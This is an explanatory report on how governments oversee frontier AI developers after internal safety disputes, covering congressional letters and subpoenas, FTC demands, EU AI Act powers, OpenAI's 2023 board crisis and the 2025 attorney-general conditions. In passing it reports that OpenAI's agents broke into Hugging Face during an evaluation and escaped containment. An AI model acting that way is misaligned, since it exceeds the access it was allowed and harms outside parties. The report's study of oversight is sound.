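# Government oversight of frontier AI developers after internal safety disputes: the tools officials have and their limits

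## Internal safety disputes and the tools officials have to examine them

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, their employees and directors have repeatedly disagreed with management about how dangerous the models are and what safeguards they need. Such a disagreement counts as an internal safety dispute once it becomes public through a resignation, dismissal, leak, complaint or board action.

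Officials have responded with letters, hearings, voluntary agreements, new statutes, binding demands for documents and lawsuits. Each is an oversight tool, meaning a way for an official to learn about a developer's conduct or change it. The tools differ greatly in legal force, but in a news report a senator's letter can look much like a subpoena from his committee.

### Why officials depend on insiders

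Outsiders can learn about a public model from customer complaints, academic tests and news reports, but they have none of these for a model that only the developer's staff use. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared the European Union's rules with laws in California and New York and a federal bill. They concluded that regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. They call the problem circular because regulators need this information to oversee companies, but can compel companies to provide it only through oversight. Internal models may also be riskier than public ones. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and may let internal systems change experimental code or start training runs.

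*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) states that, across the industry, most available information about developers' practices is what developers deliberately disclose. Companies write these disclosures themselves, whether they are voluntary or mandatory. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report on the capabilities and usage of internal models, and on the safety measures and governance around them. These reports would tell officials much more than they know now, but developers would still write them.

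An employee who objects is often the first source of information that contradicts the company's account. The employee may know that managers cut a test short or that a particular memo exists, and officials can request a memo much more easily if they can name it. Public objections also attract political attention. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left the industry in September 2026 and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier staff warnings and included lawmakers who seldom engage with the subject. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities.

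### What a dispute does not prove

A public objection shows that someone with inside access disagrees, but not that they are right. Whether officials can find out depends first on the kind of claim. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist who backed Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Officials may find that forecast alarming, but no document in Anthropic's files could confirm or refute it, and it involves no allegation that anyone broke a rule. A claim that a company kept a test running after it saw warning signs is much easier to check, because logs and messages should confirm or contradict it.

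The dissenter may also lack some of the facts. Someone who worked on one evaluation may not know that another team repeated it, or that managers postponed a release for reasons they shared with only a few people. People who leave companies sometimes have other grievances too. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger legal protection, reports that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee and said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns, and that she flatly denies the charge. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 also reject the company's explanation, which was that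 they mishandled sensitive information.

When someone leaves an AI developer after giving a safety warning, why the person left and whether the warning was sound are separate questions. They need different evidence, because a company can have a good reason to dismiss someone whose warning is correct and can also punish someone whose warning is wrong.

### The tools, by the source of their force

What separates the tools is mostly what stands behind them if the company says no.

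| Tool | Who can use it | What happens if the company refuses | Can officials check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or invitation | Any legislator or official | No legal penalty; possibly bad publicity, or a subpoena later | Rarely, since the company chooses what to send |
| Voluntary commitment | Any government that can persuade a company to make a promise | No penalty for the broken promise by itself | Only if the promise includes outside access |
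| Standing duty to disclose | A legislature creates it; a public authority receives the reports | The company breaks the statute, and the state can act against it | Seldom; the California and New York laws lack independent verification |
| Compelled demand | A congressional committee, the Federal Trade Commission, the European Commission | Court enforcement and contempt in the United States; fines in the EU | Partly, through original documents and sworn testimony; EU officials can also test the model |
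| Condition attached to an approval | An authority that can block what the company wants to do | The company cannot lawfully go ahead | Often, because the authority can ask for more while the company waits |
| Protection for insiders | A legislature creates it; the employee invokes it | An employer that retaliates faces a legal claim | It gives officials a second source to compare with the company's account |
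| Lawsuit | An agency or attorney general with authority under a statute | The court can order answers and remedies | Yes, if the case gets as far as evidence; a settlement can come first |

A voluntary commitment is a public promise to a government that creates no legal duty by itself, but it can have legal consequences under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, treats a practice as deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer (FTC, 2025). Advertising a safeguard that a company does not have may meet that definition. It is far less clear whether a promise to a government about catastrophic risk counts as a statement to consumers.

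A standing duty to disclose has one large advantage over any request, which is that the official does not need to know what to ask. The leading American example is SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025. Kwon and Casper read both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as requiring quarterly summaries of internal use and reports of serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But the state receives confidential summaries of risk, not the underlying test data. Neither law defines how "extensively" a company must use a model internally before the duties apply.

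When officials attach conditions to an approval, the company bears the consequences of delay. For example, companies that plan a large acquisition must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and then wait. If officials want more information, they issue a "second request", which extends the wait. The companies have no obligation to answer it, but they cannot legally complete the deal until they do, so they usually have a strong reason to cooperate. Drug makers are in a comparable position, since they must give regulators trial protocols and results before and during testing. Kwon and Casper observe that AI regulation mostly does the opposite, requiring few disclosures until a company releases a model to outsiders.

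Whistleblower protections make it less risky for employees to speak up, but they don't give officials access to a company's files. Whether an employee is protected depends on what they report and to whom. Ordinary whistleblower law covers people who report violations of the law, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, so it is little help to someone worried about a danger that no law yet forbids. SB 53 includes its own protections, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by covering current and former employees and contractors, and by protecting reports that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described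 the bill as still pending on 5 November 2026. Even under a good statute, an employee who faces retaliation still has to prove why the employer acted.

Lawsuits are the slowest tool and demand the most from officials, who must allege that a company broke a specific law. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging violations of consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A suit can end in an enforceable order, but it can also end without any finding about what happened. In the FTC's administrative cases, for example, a company may accept a binding order without admitting liability.

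### Requested and compelled information

An information request is a demand for answers or documents, and it is binding only if a statute or subpoena power backs it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's 1927 explanation of why legislatures need binding requests: "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete". Headlines often use "demands answers" for four kinds of demand, and the recipient's position is different in each.

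A letter from an individual member of Congress does not legally require a response. Members may investigate on their own initiative, but they generally cannot issue subpoenas without the backing of their chamber or a committee. The Department of Justice takes the same view of members' requests to federal agencies, which may choose whether to answer. Writing jointly gives members no additional legal power. This was true of the twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October 2026, an episode covered in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

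A letter from a committee or subcommittee chair is still only a request, though a chair is better placed than other members to obtain a subpoena. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September 2026 with 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI could lawfully have ignored the deadline, but lying in a reply would have risked prosecution, because the criminal ban on false statements covers any investigation that a committee or subcommittee properly authorises.

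A committee subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Most House committees let the chair issue one alone. The Congressional Research Service lists only two Senate panels whose chairs can do so without the consent of the ranking member, the senior member from the other party. They are the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Hawley's subcommittee is part of the same committee but is not listed, so he would probably need his ranking member's agreement or the full committee chair's help.

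If a company defies a subpoena, Congress has two main routes. It can refer the matter to the Justice Department as criminal contempt, a misdemeanour that carries a fine and up to a year in prison. The executive branch then controls the prosecution, and a conviction does not necessarily produce the documents. Congress can also ask a federal court to order compliance. This is slower to punish anyone but more likely to yield the information, because a company that defies the judge risks contempt of court. The Senate has a statute for such suits, but the House does not, and its power to sue has long been litigated.

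The FTC's civil investigative demand is much like a subpoena but can also require written answers to questions. The statute, as published by Justia, lets the agency issue a demand before starting any proceeding but requires it to state the suspected conduct and the law that conduct may have broken. The recipient can ask the full Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the agency has to go to federal court. The FTC tells businesses to respond "in a reasonable and timely manner or face legal consequences". According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

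The purpose of each power limits what officials can ask. Congress investigates in order to legislate, so a committee can compel evidence about a danger that no law yet prohibits. A civil investigative demand must concern a possible violation, so it is poorly suited to a dispute about risks that no statute addresses. The FTC can also order written reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act for general studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

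In the European Union, *Article 91* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply any information necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider may reply through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for what they send.

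European officials can also evaluate a model themselves. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, a law firm's copy of the provision, allows this when the provider's answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The official summary in the European Commission's *Article 92* adds that the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, and that a provider that refuses faces fines. A committee of Congress can obtain a company's test results, but no comparable statute lets it run the tests again.

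### Four tests of effectiveness

A tool's legal force alone is a poor predictor of its results, because a company may answer a voluntary request in full but fight a subpoena for a year. The answers to four questions are a better measure of what a tool achieved.

One test is whether officials learned something that was not already public. They may learn more from a short, grudging reply than from a long one that consists entirely of published blog posts. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported that House members wrote to OpenAI asking for incident logs by 24 August 2026 and received only some of them, on 31 August. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright; OpenAI denies the claims.) If those logs were not public, the letter achieved something despite its weakness. Outsiders may be unable to apply this test to FTC investigations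 for years, because the agency generally keeps them confidential.

An outside evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices, can help officials verify what they have learned, but only within the access it gets. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR took no payment for the work. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, the assessment concentrated on one week of activity and did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour, which is perhaps the most important fact for a legislator. Hawley asserted in his letter that OpenAI knew and carried on, and the assessment could neither confirm nor refute this. CNA reported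 that OpenAI did not respond to an out-of-hours request from Reuters for comment on the letter.

Evidence that a company has changed its conduct has to be something the company did, such as releasing former staff from a contract, delaying a model, or giving an evaluator access and maintaining it. A promise to change is easier to obtain, and officials can mistake it for actual change if they stop checking once they have it.

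The last and usually hardest question is whether the change can be traced to the tool, because pressure on a company tends to come from several directions at once. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Hawley's letter has the same date, California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors that day, and Coxon's warning was spreading across social media that week. Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence which of these influenced the company, or whether it had already decided. Sayidali and colleagues credited media coverage for OpenAI's 2024 retreat from exit agreements that barred departing staff from criticising it, and said the law had offered little protection.

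Some evidence of what caused a company's change is stronger than timing alone. There is little doubt when a legal order spells out the change, or when the company complies with an unusual detail that appeared only in the official demand. The order of events can also rule out a tool as the original cause. The twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause on model work in place until independent oversight exists. OpenAI had begun the pause before they wrote, so their letter could at most prolong it.

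## The OpenAI board crisis of 2023 and the conditions set by attorneys general in 2025

In OpenAI's best-known internal safety dispute, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. No government official took part, and none had a mandate over AI safety that would have justified an inquiry afterwards. Two state attorneys general still obtained safety conditions from OpenAI two years later, because it was legally a charity and wanted to restructure.

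### The dismissal and its reversal

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at many tasks, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and kept control of it, though Microsoft became the largest investor. The nonprofit's directors therefore owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

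Four of the six directors removed Altman, saying publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*). They gave no examples. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and investors pressed for Altman's return.

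Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, briefly took over as chief executive. She later testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had asked the directors for a fuller justification because she feared OpenAI would collapse, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board as part of the settlement. The directors gave way without a court overruling them, because the staff could leave and investors could pay them to work elsewhere, which would have left the nonprofit controlling very little.

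### How far safety was the cause

Most of the evidence about the directors' motives comes from people with a stake in the answer. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had withheld information from the board and had inaccurately described the company's formal safety processes several times. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, replied that an outside review had ruled out safety as the reason.

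More details emerged in May 2026 from testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Murati testified that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviews models before release. She said she did not think he was telling the truth. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with the board.

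OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who played a major part in Altman's dismissal, said he had spent months gathering evidence beforehand. Other witnesses said Altman resisted the board's oversight (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). When questioned about such accusations, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of them.

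Some of these witnesses had reasons to favour one side. Murati now runs her own AI company, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it did not have to decide whether OpenAI's safety practices were sound. Before the jurors came in, the judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Associated Press, 2026, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial*).

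The law firm WilmerHale, hired by a committee of the new board, conducted the outside review that Taylor relied on. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but kept the full report private. According to the summary, the firm interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman. It found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances and its statements to investors had not caused the decision. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

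These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Nobody has produced evidence that a dangerous model or a failed test prompted the dismissal. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati for the last days of the crisis, said at the time that no specific disagreement about safety had caused it. But directors learn about safety mostly from the chief executive and his staff. If Toner and Murati are right, the directors no longer trusted what they were told about the safety checks, among other things, and so could not tell whether the checks worked. To test that reading against the summary, an official would have needed WilmerHale's full report and interview notes.

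### Which officials had grounds to look

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, had the most direct way to investigate OpenAI. Its rules against fraud cover private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. The board's announcement that Altman had not been candid gave the SEC reason to ask whether he had also misled investors. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the agency was investigating that question and examining Altman's internal communications.

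The SEC's question was narrow. If Altman had told investors the truth and misled only his colleagues about a safety review, the agency would have had little to pursue. Like the FTC, it rarely discloses an inquiry that does not lead to a case.

State attorneys general had broader grounds to act. California's attorney general is primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that they follow their founding documents, and protecting their assets. According to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), this authority comes from the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act and extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. In Delaware, where OpenAI's founders incorporated it, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity",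 according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Neither power is specific to AI. An attorney general enforcing charity law asks whether a charity's assets and decisions serve its stated purpose, and would ask the same of a hospital or a museum. But OpenAI's purpose includes the safe development of AGI, so an official could treat neglect of safety as a departure from that purpose.

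Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, repeatedly took up the matter after Altman's dismissal, according to The Markup (2025). Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* told both attorneys general that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit enterprise since at least November 2023. Delaware opened its review on 9 October 2024, almost a year after the crisis, in response to news that OpenAI planned to convert.

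### The review of the restructuring

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business and given the nonprofit shares as compensation. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) reported Taylor's statement that any restructuring would leave the nonprofit in existence and give it full value for its stake. That addressed compensation, but Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also wanted the nonprofit to keep control and its safety mission to come before profit.

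The office of Delaware's attorney general disclosed its investigation into OpenAI's reorganization plan in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's case, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also examining the plan, but his office declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025. According to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the office thought that Musk had not shown how his suit would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself.

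Others asked Bonta to go much further. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* called on him to sue, halt the restructuring and move the charitable assets to independent nonprofits. OpenAI (2025) replied in a May letter to Bonta that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so. The petitioners had also raised the question of whether California or Delaware law applied. This could have become a serious obstacle for Bonta, since courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal governance.

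OpenAI could have fought over such points, but it had little time. Fortune reported that the company needed Bonta's approval and had to finish the restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Formally, each attorney general was deciding whether to object, but an objection would probably have led to a lawsuit that could easily have outlasted the deadline.

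In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would instead control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Jennings attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. In its announcement, OpenAI also credited talks with the two offices, as well as advice from civic leaders. Companies and the officials pressing them rarely agree about why a company changed course, so the evidence that officials influenced the decision is stronger here than for most of the letters and hearings that followed other disputes.

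Jennings's office spent the following months on the details, with independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis advising it. During the review, both attorneys general also met OpenAI about an issue outside the transaction, its chatbot's interactions with children, and Bonta wrote to the company about it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The final California agreement includes a promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

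### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain, which had urged both officials to block the restructuring, counts 20 concessions and finds nearly all of them in both documents. The table lists the concessions most relevant to safety, with limits that follow from the California text.

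| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Only the nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Lasts while the nonprofit holds its special "Class N" shares, which it may choose to give up |
| Basis for safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Covers only "safety and security issues", which the text does not define |
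| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety | Depends on a separate contract between the nonprofit and the company |
| Power to halt a release | The committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | No duty to tell officials or the public when it uses the power |
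| The committee chair | The chair stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the safety information its directors receive | An observer has no vote |
| Notice to officials | 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker appointment rights | Covers corporate changes, not safety incidents |
| Meetings and reports | Senior executives meet officials quarterly and nonprofit directors do so twice a year; the company publishes an annual report on its mission | No duty to publish what was said in the meetings |

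Most of the committee's powers already existed. The nonprofit's board had defined them in September 2024, and the chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said the agreements largely confirmed them, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. OpenAI must now also notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority. The committee had four members when the agreements were signed. Altman had left the year before, but every member except Kolter also sat on OpenAI's board. Both agreements gave OpenAI a year to have at least one director besides Kolter who served only on the nonprofit's board.

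The notice duty has an odd scope for an agreement about safety. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give California three weeks' notice before it moves its headquarters out of the state, but does not require it to report that a model has escaped from a test. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" for the regular meetings, so Bonta's staff can ask about incidents, but they would first have to suspect that one had occurred.

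If OpenAI breaks a promise, California can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum does not specify a fine or other penalty. OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone, and Bonta's decision not to object is conditional on the accuracy of what the company told him. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the corporate changes that require notice.

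### The conditions in 2026

In November 2025 Kolter would not say whether his committee had ever stopped or delayed a model, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more data had held up a release. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, points out that he gave few details of when or why this happened.

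His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does something. It does not show that the agreements made a difference, since either delay may have happened before October 2025. The testimony became public through a private litigant's trial against OpenAI rather than through disclosure by the attorneys general.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 happened during an evaluation, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented it. The committee's authority to oversee safety practices in model development and require safeguards could have prevented it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the agents, or whether the committee had any role before the breach. After the breach, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

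The difficulty may be partly due to limited capacity. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. By September 2026, a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The two directors it added in July joined both boards.

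Not For Private Gain also assessed each of the 20 commitments. It rated five as met, including the committee's power to halt releases, and three as possibly broken. It listed eight as "presumed compliant", largely because nothing public suggested a violation. Those eight include the regular meetings with the attorneys general, whose frequency and content are not public. The group opposed the restructuring and wants stricter oversight, so it had reason to look hard for violations, but it could not confirm either compliance or a violation for much of the agreement.

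The attorneys general have acted more visibly since the breach, but with powers that did not come from the 2025 agreements. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served an investigative subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), concerns cybersecurity incidents and does not mention the memorandum. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and explaining the steps it had taken, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

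A year after Jennings decided not to object, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

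The subpoenas suggest that the regular meetings had not given officials everything they wanted to know. The meetings may have helped officials word the subpoenas, but neither office has said how it prepared them.

### Whether the conditions bind

Jennings argued that the agreement gives safety legal priority within OpenAI, and said that she and Bonta had a continuing duty to hold the company to it. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware praised the agreement for keeping a nonprofit in control while leaving the company free to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). The officials' legal case is reasonable. The company's charter now contains the rule on safety decisions, and both attorneys general kept the right to go to court, as *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* explains. A director who approved a risky release to please shareholders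 would break the company's charter as well as a promise to a government.

Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome was contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. He also thought it unusual for a minority shareholder to oversee the company. The nonprofit held about 26 per cent, then worth $130 billion, KPBS (2025) reported.

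Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was harsher. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), he called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors tried to use their control in November 2023 but could not make their decision last. The 2025 conditions confirm the nonprofit's legal authority, but the old board did not fail for lack of legal authority. Staff and investors overwhelmed it, and they could do the same to a new board. In September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board.

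Kolter's committee may be better placed than the old board was because it can ask for a delay of a few weeks without threatening anyone's job or shares, and the company can comply without a public fight. It is unknown whether the committee could insist on stopping a product that OpenAI urgently needed to sell, since Kolter reported no resistance to the delays it had requested.

Critics also want the attorneys general to reopen the deal. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta in May 2026 to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to examine whether its board was independent enough. The coalition believes the Musk trial suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts during the review. If Bonta found that it had, he would have a strong argument that his consent was no longer valid, because the memorandum depends on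 OpenAI's assurance that its information was accurate.

### Why the tool fits one company

The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI had begun as a charity and needed their cooperation by a deadline. Officials have this leverage over few other frontier developers. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary listed company. Neither holds charitable assets the way OpenAI does, so an attorney general worried about their safety practices would have to use a different law.

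Even with OpenAI, officials lost most of this opportunity once the deal closed. Since then, officials who believe the company has broken a condition have had to prove it in court while OpenAI keeps operating.

A planned stock market listing could restore some of that leverage. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. If the listing requires the nonprofit to consent to a change of control or to weaker appointment rights, the attorneys general would get 21 days' notice. They could demand further information before the notice counted as complete. But OpenAI could design the listing to avoid those changes.

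Much would then depend on who holds the two offices and how much they care about AI oversight. Companies that expect to face an attorney general have a reason to care who is elected. In September 2026, a new political group linked to the AI industry was paying for advertisements in Delaware's Democratic primary for attorney general (Baker, 2026, *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*).

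## Departures, exit agreements and letters from Congress in 2024

Six months after Altman's return, the two people who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than humans left the company. Reporters then found that former employees who criticised OpenAI risked losing their shares. Members of Congress responded with letters and a hearing, but OpenAI had withdrawn the contract terms that caused most of the outrage before the first letter arrived.

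### The resignations and the exit agreements

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to steer AI systems much smarter than people. Both resigned in May 2024, the same week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Sutskever did not criticise the company in public, but Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Two Democratic members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), later quoted this line in a letter to Altman.

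OpenAI disbanded the team, as ITPro Today noted that summer in *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said the team's leaders and many of its key researchers left after struggling to get the resources they needed.

The news site Vox reported on the exit agreements within days of Leike's post. As Warren and Trahan summarised them, the agreements barred departing employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Anyone who broke the promise could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars.

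OpenAI had a second possible way to pressure former employees. Its shares did not trade on a stock market, so employees could usually sell them only at "tender offers", occasional sales that the company organised. If OpenAI excluded a former employee from these sales, that person would still own the equity but might be unable to sell it.

On 23 May, less than a week after the Vox report, OpenAI sent a memo releasing former employees from the non-disparagement terms. Altman later said the company had never used its right to cancel vested equity. Even if that is true, the clause could have kept people quiet, because they had to decide whether to speak without knowing whether OpenAI would enforce it.

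The release covered non-disparagement agreements, which stop former staff from criticising a company even on the basis of public facts. It did not cover confidentiality agreements, which stop them from revealing internal information. After May, a former employee could call OpenAI reckless but might still face a legal claim for describing an unpublished test result.

Current and former employees of several frontier developers addressed this problem in an open letter on 4 June, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Saunders signed it and attached the text to his testimony. The signatories argued that companies know far more than anyone else about their models' risks, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell civil society. They wrote that employees could fill that gap, but that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the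 companies that might be at fault.

The letter asked companies to make four commitments:

- They would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against people who raised concerns about risk, or take away their vested benefits.
- They would create a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
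- They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The commitment on confidential information was the most demanding, because companies would have to tolerate some leaks. But the signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it first.

In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024).

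### The complaint to the SEC

Meanwhile, insiders had found an existing law that applied to the exit agreements. Stephen M. Kohn, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers, said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) that his firm had filed a formal complaint with the SEC. He followed it with a letter to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. The letter became public on 13 July, judging by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024).

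The whistleblowers had given the letter to both the SEC and Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, whose office shared it with the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

Warren and Trahan quoted the letter's four main allegations: that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, that the agreements were confidential, and that employees had to give up any whistleblower rewards.

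Kohn said the agreements clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, and might also break federal law on obstruction of justice. OpenAI's spokespeople replied that the company had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process and that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency.

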